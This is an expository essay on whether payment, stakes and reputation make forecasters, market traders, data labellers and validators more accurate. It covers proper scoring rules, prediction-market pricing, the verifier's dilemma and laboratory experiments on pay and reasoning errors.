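# Do Economic Incentives Make Crowd and Validator Judgements More Accurate?

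## What counts as an incentive and what counts as accuracy

Many institutions depend on forecasters, peer reviewers, traders and data labellers to judge whether something is true or likely. An incentive for accuracy is a rule that ties these people's earnings or reputation to whether they turn out to be right. Betting markets, quiz prizes, forecasting leaderboards and bonuses for correct labels all use such rules. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether they improve judgement.

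*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes a rough divide between economists and psychologists over financial incentives. Economists presume that people in experiments do not work for free, and that they work harder and more effectively when good performance earns more. Psychologists tend to think that people already want to do well. On this view, more money might increase effort, but effort will not help someone who lacks the relevant principle, such as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

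Each discipline's methods reflected its view. Economics journals came to expect experimenters to pay for performance, but psychologists did so much less often. In *Experimental practices in economics*, Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) reviewed ten years of the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* and found financial incentives in 48 of 186 studies. Only 10 of those 48 compared payment with no payment, or one payment scheme with another, so very few could show whether payment made a difference. Economists could dismiss many of the errors that psychologists reported by arguing that nobody had paid the subjects to avoid them.

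Experimental economists have since heard the same complaint about their own work, because they usually pay participants only a couple of hours' wages. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues quote Richard Thaler's summary of the objection: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." They reason that large payments should remove most systematic errors if the cause is low motivation, but should have little effect if the cause is the difficulty of the reasoning. Before publishing their results, they asked 68 researchers for predictions, and on average the researchers expected performance to improve by 25% with ordinary laboratory pay and by another 25% with very high pay.

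### Crowds, validators and ground truth

In this literature, a crowd is a set of people who judge the same question and whose answers are combined into one. The classic case is a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. About 800 people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guessers won prizes. Galton (1907) analysed the 787 usable entries in *Vox Populi*. The middle guess was 1,207 lb and the carcass weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%.

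A validator is a person or program appointed or paid to decide whether a claim, result or output is correct. Examples include journal referees, auditors and workers who check other workers' labels. Often only two or three validators judge an item, so averaging their judgements does little to cancel out individual mistakes.

Ground truth is the correct answer against which a judgement can later be scored. For the ox, it was the weight on the butcher's scale, and for an election, it is the result, which comes on a known date. There may never be a ground truth for a referee's opinion that a paper deserves publication. Payment for accuracy then has to be based on something else, usually a comparison between judges, which is the idea behind peer prediction.

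### Kinds of incentive

Flat pay is a fixed sum for taking part, so it gives judges no extra reason to be right. An accuracy bonus depends on how accurate the answer is. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Libby and Lipe that used both. Subjects studied 28 procedures that accountants look for when auditing a firm and later tried to recall them. Some received $2 whatever they remembered. Others earned 10 cents for each correct item, and the top five also won $5 each.

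With a stake, the judge puts up money or tokens they already hold and loses them if wrong. Missing a $10 bonus and losing a $10 stake may both leave a judge $10 worse off than if they had been right, but the stake also requires them to own $10 and be willing to risk it, which keeps some people out. The sixpenny ticket at Plymouth was a very small stake in this sense.

Play money lets traders compete without the risk of losing real money. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) lists several markets of this kind, including the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people traded on film revenues with a virtual currency, and NewsFutures, where traders could redeem virtual currency for monthly prizes such as a television. The distinction between play and real money is not always clear. Hewlett-Packard and Siemens ran internal markets with real money, but to get employees to trade, the firms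 either gave them a starting portfolio or matched their deposits, so part of the money employees risked was not originally theirs.

The remaining kind of incentive is reputation. A forecaster with a public record gains or loses standing with each result, and good standing can later lead to invitations, promotion or pay. Reputation needs no budget, but it works as an incentive only if the audience notices who was right.

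People already have other motives when these incentives are introduced. Camerer and Hogarth point out that unpaid subjects may want to look clever by answering fast, or to produce the result they think the experimenter wants. Some enjoy thinking hard, and such people volunteer for experiments more often. An experiment that finds no effect of payment may therefore have recruited people who were already trying.

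### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It suits yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For quantities, such as the weight of an ox, the equivalent is the size of the error. When judges state probabilities, however, the share correct loses most of the information in their answers, because someone who gives an event a 51% chance and someone who gives it a 99% chance both count as right if it happens.

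The Brier score keeps that information. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.36, so the bolder forecaster pays more for the mistake. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. Researchers average the score over many questions, since a single result mostly reflects luck.

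Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. For example, three forecasters might each give a chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 60 of 200 days. Ana knows the long-run average and says 30% every day. Ben studies the sky and says 90% on 50 days, 45 of them wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of them wet. Carl sorts the days exactly as Ben does but says 100% instead of 90% and 0% instead of 10%.

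| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Share correct | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% every day | Yes | 70% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% or 10% | Yes | 90% | 0.09 |
| Carl | 100% or 0% | No | 90% | 0.10 |

The share correct treats any forecast above 50% as a prediction of rain. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. Carl gets as many days right as Ben, and only the Brier score and the calibration check show his overconfidence. An incentive could change one of these measures without changing the others, so the choice of measure affects what a study can find.

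Scores also depend on the questions. Tomorrow's weather in a desert is easier to forecast than whether there will be a recession next year, and a forecaster who answers only easy questions will get a good Brier score. Differences in questions were a problem for an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money markets, published in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Its author, who runs an AI forecasting company and once worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, wanted to compare them with play-money and no-money sites, but too few of the questions overlapped. Scores also depend on timing. A price a week before the result reflects information that nobody had three months earlier, so the author measured accuracy separately at 7, 30 and 90 days before markets settled.

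### Four ways an incentive can work

If a group's judgements become more accurate after a reward is added, the judges may have tried harder or reported more honestly, different people may have chosen or been chosen to judge, or the judges may have been weighted differently.

Most people expect incentives to improve accuracy by increasing effort. In Libby and Lipe's experiment, subjects on a bonus spent about three minutes longer on the task and recalled 12.0 items on average, against 9.8 for those on flat pay. The extra effort made little difference when subjects only had to recognise items on a list, where the bonus group scored 16.3 and the flat-pay group 15.8.

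Honest reporting is a separate matter, because people often know more than they say. A builder might tell a client that the kitchen will be ready by Christmas but decline to bet on it. His belief is the same in both cases, but the bet gives him a financial reason to report it truthfully. Camerer and Hogarth see a similar effect in experiments on choice, where people say they are more generous and more willing to take risks when the sums are hypothetical than they prove to be when the sums are real. People in a firm can have a strong motive to shade the truth. Traders in the Siemens market priced a software project as certain to miss its deadline, while the company's planning tools still suggested that it could be finished on time. This looks like an effect of honest reporting, although the traders may also have known things that the planners did not.

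Selection concerns who answers. If a pub charges £10 to enter its football quiz, people who know nothing about football don't enter, and the average score rises even though nobody has learned anything. Galton credited the sixpenny ticket at Plymouth with a similar effect, writing that it "deterred practical joking".

Weighting concerns how much each answer counts. For example, when four friends disagree about the way back to the station, the group might follow the one who offers to bet £20 on turning left while the other three shrug. A market similarly gives more weight to a confident trader who buys more than a hesitant one. Weights can change a result even when the incentives stay the same. Galton's two estimates of the ox's weight came from the same cards, filled in by the same people for the same prize. He first used the median, which was 9 lb too high. The mean, which Galton (1907) gave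 three weeks later in *Ballot Box*, was 1,197 lb, an error of 1 lb.

Effort and honesty change what a given judge reports, while selection and weighting can make the group more accurate even if no individual improves. If an editor appoints three referees, pays them a bonus for being right and counts their votes equally, the bonus can increase effort and honesty, but it can do little else unless it changes who agrees to review. An open market can use all four channels at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed to the market's accuracy.

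### How a market price becomes a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract pays $1 and currently costs 70 cents. A trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, while a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance, and observers read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%.

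In the summer of 2003 the betting exchange Tradesports listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, left his post by the end of August. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that it traded at around $40 early on. On 31 July it jumped to about $80 within minutes of the first reports that he was about to resign. It fell back towards $50 as August went on and he remained in his post, then closed at $96 on the day he issued a letter giving 29 August as his departure date.

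Reading a price as a probability assumes that traders care only about expected gain and not about risk, which is reasonable for small sums. The price may also be some way from traders' average estimate of the probability. The economist Charles Manski imagined a market in which every trader risks exactly $100. At a price of 66.7 cents, a buyer can afford 150 contracts, while a seller, who risks only the remaining 33.3 cents on each, can sell 300. Purchases and sales then balance only if there are two buyers for every seller. We can infer from the price that two-thirds of traders put the chance above 66.7%, but not what their average estimate is.

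Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, answer that traders do not normally risk a fixed sum, but bet more when the price looks further from the truth. Under one standard model of how people value wealth, the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's wealth, which matches the simple average if rich and poor traders hold similar views. Other models they tried usually gave prices close to the simple average. A market therefore weights traders' judgements by the money behind them, which favours knowledgeable traders only to the extent that they are richer or bet more boldly.

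### Why an accurate market does not yet show that money helps

A market's good record shows that its prices were accurate. To tell whether the money made them accurate, we need to know how accurate forecasts on the same questions would have been without it, and the usual comparisons don't show this. In the four US presidential elections up to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points in the final week, while the last Gallup polls missed by 2.1. But pollsters ask people how they will vote, not who will win, and the traders could read the polls before they traded.

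Closer comparisons show less benefit from money. Traders using virtual currency on the Hollywood Stock Exchange forecast the opening takings of 489 films quite accurately. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that real-money and play-money markets on American football both outperformed all but a handful of some 2,000 self-described experts. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank opened a market in economic statistics whose first-year forecasts were about as accurate as the plain average of a survey of about 50 professional forecasters, who had not bet on their answers. However, that first year covered at most 16 releases of any one statistic, and a later analysis found that the market forecasts contained all the information in the survey and more. Besides the money, the market and the survey also differed in who took part and how their answers were combined.

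The same difficulty arose with the ox competition within weeks. A reader in Cornwall, F. H. Perry-Coste, wrote to *Nature* that most entrants in such contests were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living. One local butcher's son, not yet thirteen, was among the best judges in his district. If Perry-Coste was right, most of the Plymouth entrants were experts, and their expertise could explain the result without the prize or the wisdom of ordinary people. Galton thought that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future organisers add a line for "Occupation" to the cards. That would have helped them assess selection, but to measure the prize's effect they would also have had to decide by lot which entrants could win one.

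## What theory predicts when the true answer becomes known

Once the true answer is known, such as the weight of an ox in a guessing contest, the organiser can pay entrants by any formula that compares their guesses with it. Some formulas give people a reason to misreport their beliefs, and some pay too little to make careful work worthwhile. Statisticians and economists have worked out how an entrant who wants to earn as much as possible would respond to each.

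### Why the quadratic rule rewards honesty

Suppose an employer asks a forecaster for the chance of rain tomorrow and pays her $10 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she says 70%, she gets $7 if it rains and $3 if it stays dry. This gives her a reason to exaggerate. If she believes 70%, she expects $5.80 from saying so and $7 from saying 100%. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) call this payment rule the linear scoring rule in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, their survey of ways to elicit beliefs.

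A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's true probability gives the highest expected score. The best known is the quadratic rule, which starts from a fixed sum and deducts a penalty equal to the Brier score. Let p be the forecaster's true belief and q the probability she reports. She expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and of q² with probability 1 − p, which comes to

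p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report does not affect p(1 − p), the penalty she expects simply because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for an event she thinks is 50% likely and 0.09 for one she thinks is 90% likely. The remainder, (q − p)², is zero if she reports her true belief and positive otherwise. If the employer pays $10 minus ten times the penalty, a forecaster who thinks the event is 70% likely expects $7.90 from reporting 70% and only $7 from reporting 100%.

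Many other rules are also proper, and *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) gives a general recipe for them. The recipe starts with any curve that bends upwards between probabilities of 0 and 1. When a forecaster reports q, her payment is set by the straight line that touches the curve at q. She receives the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not, so her expected payment is the line's height at her true belief p. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so her expected payment is highest when she reports p.

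The logarithmic rule, which pays a fixed sum plus a multiple of the natural logarithm of q, also fits this recipe. The payment depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. However, the payment has no lower limit, so a forecaster who declares an event impossible would owe an infinite amount if it happened. Experimenters therefore have to cap the loss, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

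All these results assume that each forecaster's reward is their score. They don't apply to contests in which only the top scorer wins, because exaggerating a forecast may offer the best chance of coming first.

### How little a small lie costs

The expected penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, so small errors lose very little. With $10 at stake, a forecaster who misstates her probability by 0.1 loses 10 × 0.1² = $0.10 on average. An error of 0.05 costs her 2.5 cents, and even an error of 0.3 costs only 90 cents. If she wants to look decisive in front of her manager, or doesn't feel like working out whether she means 60% or 70%, the rule gives her little reason to be more careful.

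A different formula would not solve this. Schlag and colleagues prove that, among proper rules with the same lowest and highest payments, every alternative to the quadratic rule gives a weaker incentive for honesty around at least one probability. The employer can pay more, but the scale has to rise from $10 to $100 for an error of 0.1 to cost $1.

The same rule pays considerably more for new information. Suppose the forecaster starts at 50% and could make a phone call that would move her to either 80% or 20%. The call would reduce her expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.16, which is worth 90 cents on the $10 scale. A quadratic rule can therefore give her a fair incentive to make the call but little incentive to report its result precisely.

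### Risk aversion and payment in lottery chances

The derivation also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) note in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* that traditional proper scoring rules are valid only for such people. But in laboratory studies most people behave as if they dislike risk, even with the small sums experimenters usually pay.

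Armantier and Treich show that under the common proper rules, risk-averse judges report probabilities closer to 50% than their true beliefs. Suppose a judge thinks an event is 80% likely and faces the $10 quadratic rule. An honest report pays $9.60 if the event happens and $3.60 if it does not. A report of 74% pays about $9.32 or $4.52. The lower report reduces her average earnings by less than 4 cents and narrows the gap between the two payments by $1.20, which can be worthwhile if she is risk-averse.

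How far she shades depends on her attitude to risk. Her best report satisfies

p(1 − q)u′(S₁) = (1 − p)q u′(S₀)

where S₁ and S₀ are her payments if the event does and does not happen, and u′ is the value she places on an extra dollar at each level of payment. If she values money by its square root, so that going from $1 to $4 matters as much to her as going from nothing to $1, the answer is a report of about 74%. Her employer cannot tell her apart from a risk-neutral judge who really believes 74%.

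Armantier and Treich find that small stakes might not limit this distortion, although the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that they would. The judge in the example would report 74% whether the scale was $10 or $10,000, because smaller sums reduce the risk and the reward for honesty in the same proportion. Smaller payments reduce the bias for people whose dislike of proportional risks grows with income, but increase it for people whose dislike shrinks with income. Smaller payments also weaken an already slight incentive.

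An outside stake in the event also distorts forecasts. For example, a manager may get a bonus if a product ships on time, while her employer pays her by a proper rule to forecast the shipping date. If she is risk-averse, she has a reason to understate the chance of shipping on time, because a pessimistic forecast pays best when she loses her bonus. Armantier and Treich show that if she can also bet on the event elsewhere, her best report is the same for all beliefs within a certain range.

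One response is to correct the reports afterwards. Offerman and colleagues first ask judges about dice rolls with known odds. If a judge says 74% when the odds are 80%, the experimenter treats her later reports of 74% as 80%.

The other approach is to pay in chances of winning. The employer fixes a single prize, say $10, and uses the score to set the probability of receiving it. A judge who believes 80% then has an 84% chance of the prize if she reports honestly and an 83.6% chance if she says 74%. She will end up with either $10 or nothing whatever she reports, so shading her forecast can no longer make a bad outcome less severe and only makes it more likely. Sandroni and Shmaya show that paying this way makes honest reporting the best strategy even if the employer does not know the judge's attitude to risk. According to Schlag and colleagues, no rule that pays a definite sum for each outcome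 can do this.

The argument for lottery payment assumes that judges combine two uncertainties, whether the event happens and whether they then win the draw, into a single chance of winning. Experimenters have tested whether people do this, and their results are discussed with the other experiments on honest reporting. Even in theory, lottery payment removes the distortion but does not strengthen the incentive to report honestly. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers the chance of winning $10 by one percentage point, so the expected loss is still 10 cents.

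### When extra effort is worth its cost

An employer may care less about how precisely judges report their beliefs than about whether they do any work before forming them. For a yes-or-no judgement with an accuracy bonus, a risk-neutral judge will make an extra effort if

s × B × g ≥ c

where s is the chance that someone scores the item, B is the bonus for being right, g is the gain in the probability of being right, and c is the cost of the effort.

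Suppose a worker judges whether customer reviews are fake. At a glance she is right 70% of the time. Reading the reviewer's history raises this to 90% but takes three minutes, which she values at 50 cents. If her employer scores one review in four and pays a bonus for each scored review she gets right, the bonus must be at least 0.50 / (0.25 × 0.2) = $10 to make reading the history worthwhile. If the employer scores every review, $2.50 is enough.

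Either way, the employer pays a careful worker an average of $2.25 per review. A worker who only glanced would earn $1.75 from the same bonus, so the employer is mostly paying for accuracy it would have had anyway.

The old disagreement between economists and psychologists is largely about the size of g. If the worker lacks a principle that the task requires, as psychologists suspected, three more minutes might improve her chances by only one percentage point. The employer would then have to offer a $50 bonus for each review, even if it scored every one. If effort made no difference, no bonus would be large enough.

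The worker decides by her own estimate of g, which may be wrong. If she overestimates her accuracy at a glance and puts it at 88%, she expects checking to add only two percentage points. She would then want a bonus of $25 to check, ten times what she would need if she knew her real accuracy.

### Rare errors and the verifier's dilemma

The bonus has to be largest when nearly everything is already correct. Suppose 95% of the items that reach a validator are correct. A validator who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time, so even a perfect check can raise accuracy by only five percentage points. If the check costs $1, the bonus must be at least $1 / 0.05 = $20 per scored item. If 99% of items are correct, it must be at least $100.

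The total bill rises even faster. The figures below assume that the employer scores every item without error, so a diligent validator always earns the bonus.

| Share of items correct | Smallest bonus per item | Total bonuses paid per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $100 |
| 95% | $20 | $400 |
| 99% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Rewarding only the errors that validators find is much cheaper. When 95% of items are correct, a reward of $20 per genuine error also covers the cost of checking, and the employer pays an average of $1 per item. But a validator who rejected everything would earn the same $1 per item without doing any work, so the employer must fine each false alarm at least $1.05. The reward still has to reach $100 when one item in a hundred is wrong, and a validator might check for days before earning anything.

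If validators instead put up a $20 stake and lose it when they approve a bad item, the employer doesn't have to fund a large reward, but must pay them enough to take the work.

The same arithmetic applies to people who check the work of AI systems. The pay needed to keep them consistently watchful rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

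The problem is worse when errors are deliberate rather than accidental, because people who cheat respond to how closely others are checking. Researchers have studied this most closely for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and check without a central authority. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, credit Luu and colleagues (2015) with naming the verifier's dilemma and describe it as a loop. If the system deters cheating, nobody cheats. If nobody cheats and checking takes resources, a verifier does best to report "Success" without checking. If verifiers stop checking, the system no longer deters cheating.

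Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can break this loop if verifiers can report only success or failure, honest work always passes and checking has a cost. When everyone submits honest work, a verifier who skips the check submits the same report as one who does it. Any scheme based on those reports must pay them the same, so the one who skips the check saves the cost of checking. Everyone being honest is therefore not a stable outcome, however large the payments.

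A stable outcome has to include some cheating. If a verifier earns $20 for catching a cheat and each check costs $1, checking is worthwhile only if at least 5% of items are fraudulent. Below that rate, verifiers stop checking and fraud becomes safe again. A $100 reward lowers the threshold to 1%, but no finite reward lowers it to zero. Some designers therefore plant errors to ensure verifiers always have something to find.

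### A market built from a scoring rule

A scoring rule pays each forecaster separately, so an employer who asks ten forecasters may get ten different probabilities and still has to combine them. An ordinary market produces a single price, but only if people trade with each other. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to avoid both problems. It always shows one current probability, which anyone can change. Each trader receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one they replaced (Hanson 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*).

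In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of an event from r to q receives

b × ln(q / r) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − r)) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a sum of money that the organiser chooses. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 gains b × ln(1.6) = 0.47b if the event happens and loses 0.92b if it does not. With b set at $100, she stands to win $47 or lose $92.

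Her trade is equivalent to buying 139 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. The price rises from 50 to 80 cents as she buys, and she pays $92 in total, or about 66 cents per contract. She therefore profits on average if the true chance is above 66%. A trader who believes the chance is 70% would expect to make $5.41 by pushing the price to 80 cents, but $8.23 by stopping at 70 cents, because the contracts bought above 70 cents cost more than she thinks they are worth. Under this rule, as under any proper scoring rule, a risk-neutral trader does best by moving the price to her own belief.

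Suppose a second trader moves the price from 0.8 down to 0.6. If the event happens, he loses $29, and the organiser pays the two traders $18 in total, the same as it would have paid one person for moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6. The payments in between cancel out, so the organiser's cost depends only on the starting and final prices. If the price starts at 0.5, then however many people trade, the most the organiser can lose is b × ln(2), or $69.

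### How a market weights its traders

Before a trade, each trader has to show that they can cover their largest possible loss. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 requires a deposit of $92, so a trader with only $20 could not do it. She could raise the price only to 0.59, however much she knew.

Wealth matters in ordinary markets too. In the model behind Wolfers and Zitzewitz's wealth-weighted average, traders value money by its logarithm, which means that each treats a loss of half their wealth as equally serious, however rich they are. Suppose Dora has $900 and thinks an event has a 60% chance, while Emil has $100 and thinks it has a 90% chance. The simple average of their beliefs is 75%, but the market price is

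(900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.63

At that price Emil buys about 116 contracts from Dora. He risks $73, nearly three-quarters of his money, because he thinks the price is far too low. Dora thinks it is slightly too high and risks $43 of her $900.

The result changes how much each trader's opinion counts in the next market. If the event happens, Emil has $143 and his opinion counts for 14% of the price instead of 10%. If it does not, he has $27 left and his opinion counts for less than 3%. Over many questions, money moves towards traders whose beliefs were closer to the truth, provided that traders keep trading and don't add outside money. On a single question, the market cannot distinguish knowledge from overconfidence or inherited wealth. Simulations by Fountain and Harrison, cited by Schlag and colleagues, showed that prices do not generally match the average belief when traders' wealth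 or risk aversion is related to what they believe.

Incentives may improve accuracy by influencing who judges which topics. Hanson (2003) argues in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that traders choose the topics on which they think they are most expert, and that those who are wrong about their expertise lose money. The organiser does not have to know in advance who the experts are.

### Who pays for informed trading

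Every dollar Emil wins comes from Dora, so why would she trade with him? A stranger who offers you 63 cents for a contract you think is worth 60 may know something you don't. If he does, you should raise your estimate and perhaps refuse to sell.

Hanson, drawing on work by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, among others, states the general result that once rational people have protected themselves against the risks they already face, they should not want to bet against each other, even if some have private information. Each would realise that one side can gain only if the other loses. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't, nobody will trade with her and the price will never reflect what she knows.

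Real markets do attract plenty of trade, so somebody must be willing to lose money. A farmer might accept a slightly bad price to insure against a poor harvest. Others enjoy gambling, overrate their own knowledge, or want to show that they stand by their opinions. Informed traders can profit from those losses, so they have a reason to do research. We should therefore expect a market on a football final to attract more money from informed traders than one on an obscure regulatory decision, unless someone subsidises the latter.

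The market scoring rule provides that subsidy openly. The organiser, whom Hanson calls the patron, accepts an expected loss in exchange for information, and a rational trader can expect to profit whenever her belief differs from the current price. The effort condition still applies, so she will do research only if it costs less than she expects to earn from it. If the research would lead her to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8, she can expect to earn about 0.19b, or $19 when b is $100.

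Later traders earn much less, because the rule pays them only for improving on the current price. Someone who correctly moves the price from 0.80 to 0.82 can expect to earn about 13 cents, so small errors may persist because correcting them isn't worth anyone's time. With b set at $10,000, the same correction would earn about $13, but the patron could lose up to $6,931 on that one question.

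## Experiments that pay for correct reasoning and estimates

An accuracy bonus is worth paying only if extra effort improves the judgement, and we cannot predict the size of that improvement from theory. Researchers have measured it by setting tasks with known answers and offering some participants more than others for correct responses. Because researchers assign the pay rates, these experiments measure how pay affects a given person's work, but not whether higher pay attracts better judges.

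### Effort and skill

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance pay. The most common result was no effect on average performance. To explain why pay helped in some tasks and not others, they compared thinking to production in a factory, with effort as the labour and the methods and rules of thumb a person already knows as the capital. More effort improves performance only if those methods suit the task, and people rarely learn many new ones in an experiment lasting an hour or two.

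People do better on memory tasks when they try harder. In an experiment by Kahneman and Peavler, participants learned pairs such as "3-frogs" and then had to name the noun that went with each number. They recalled 55% of the nouns when a correct answer earned 5 cents and 18% when it earned 1 cent. Their pupils also widened slightly more for the higher sum, a physical sign of mental effort.

Trying harder helps little when a task is very easy or very hard. In another pupil study, participants heard four digits and repeated them with 0 or 1 added to each. Higher pay widened their pupils but did not improve their accuracy, which was already 88% at low pay. Real money also did not improve bids in Samuelson and Bazerman's problem about bidding for a company, because hardly anyone can work out the best bid.

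An accounting experiment by Awasthi and Pratt provides some of the clearest evidence that the effect of incentives depends on skill. Overall, a bonus of about $2.40 per correct answer reduced the share of participants making errors only from 46% to 41%. Among those who scored highly on a test of perceptual ability, the share fell from 44% to 21%, while the other participants did not improve.

Trying harder can also lead people to abandon a good method. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked participants to predict from students' grades which students had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents per correct prediction tended to use their own judgement instead and got 63% right.

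Camerer and Hogarth reviewed studies they happened to know about and studies from four leading economics journals, and they invited readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures. They also cited a more systematic review by Jenkins and colleagues, which found that pay usually increased the quantity of work. Only six of its 47 studies measured quality, and pay had weak effects on it. Paying people to label data, for example, may increase the number of labels more easily than it improves their quality.

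Pay often reduced the spread of answers even when it left the average unchanged, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. The smaller spread matters more to an editor with two or three referees than to the organiser of a large crowd.

### A month's income for a correct answer

In Camerer and Hogarth's review, introducing pay helped more often than increasing it, but few of the experiments offered sums that would matter much to the participants. Enke and colleagues therefore recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford to offer more than a month's income.

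Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, without knowing that a bonus would follow. They then answered two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, with the amount randomly assigned by session. The median student's income was about $120 a month. To make the offer credible, the researchers used a laboratory with a strict rule against deceiving participants. Two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact size of the bonus.

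The questions tested for four well-known errors. The first is base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something is. One problem stated that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is 8 in 103, or 7.8%, but most people's estimates are far too high. An easier version gave the counts and a diagram.

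The second task was a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A friend claims that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. The student sees a 3, an 8, a green card and a brown card, and must turn over only the cards that could show the claim is false. The correct choice is the 8 and the brown card, but people often turn over the green one. The same puzzle is much easier when it is framed as catching under-age drinkers in a bar.

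The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the tempting answer is 10.

| Task | Correct, flat fee | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Largest gain the data allow | Extra time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
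| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | +10 points | 18 points | 56 seconds |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | 11% | −3 points | 4 points | 142 seconds |
| Base rates, counts | 25% | 25% | +8 points | 18 points | 191 seconds |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 12% | 19% | −5 points | 3 points | 52 seconds |
| Card puzzle, bar | 53% | 59% | +3 points | 14 points | 29 seconds |

The last three columns compare the $130 bonus with the $1.30 bonus, and the "largest gain" is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant.

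The remaining error was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Each student generated a number close to either 20 or 80 from their phone number and year of birth. They then answered questions such as whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimates. Students with the high number estimated about 30 points higher than those with the low number, whichever bonus they were offered.

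Students tried harder for the large bonus. They spent 39% longer on each question than students offered $1.30, who took no longer than those paid the flat fee. But an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer.

The pattern fits Camerer and Hogarth's account. Anyone who checks the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem will find that a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 shillings. Someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result has no such check. Students may also have seen no need for more work. Their average confidence ranged from 4.6 to 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 and hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

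These errors are a particular problem for crowds. If nearly everyone overestimates the chance of cancer, adding more people does not bring the average closer to 7.8%. Higher pay was least effective on the abstract problems, where a shared misunderstanding is most likely.

The comparison between the flat fee and the bonuses is weaker, because the flat-fee questions always came first, when students may have been fresher or less practised. Students also had no chance to take a statistics course or ask a friend. As Camerer and Hogarth point out, laboratory studies hold skill nearly fixed, so they may understate what incentives achieve when people have months to learn.

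### Small effects across many studies

*Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) pooled many experiments that used more ordinary sums and directly compared paid and unpaid groups on the Cognitive Reflection Test, with 2,836 participants in total. Pay improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen paid participant would outscore a randomly chosen unpaid one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if pay made no difference.

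An earlier and much larger meta-analysis of the test found no effect of incentives. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed its data on 39,385 people and found that both payment and its size mattered when they included only studies with monetary incentives. This is weaker evidence than their pooled experiments because studies that paid participants may differ in other ways from those that didn't.

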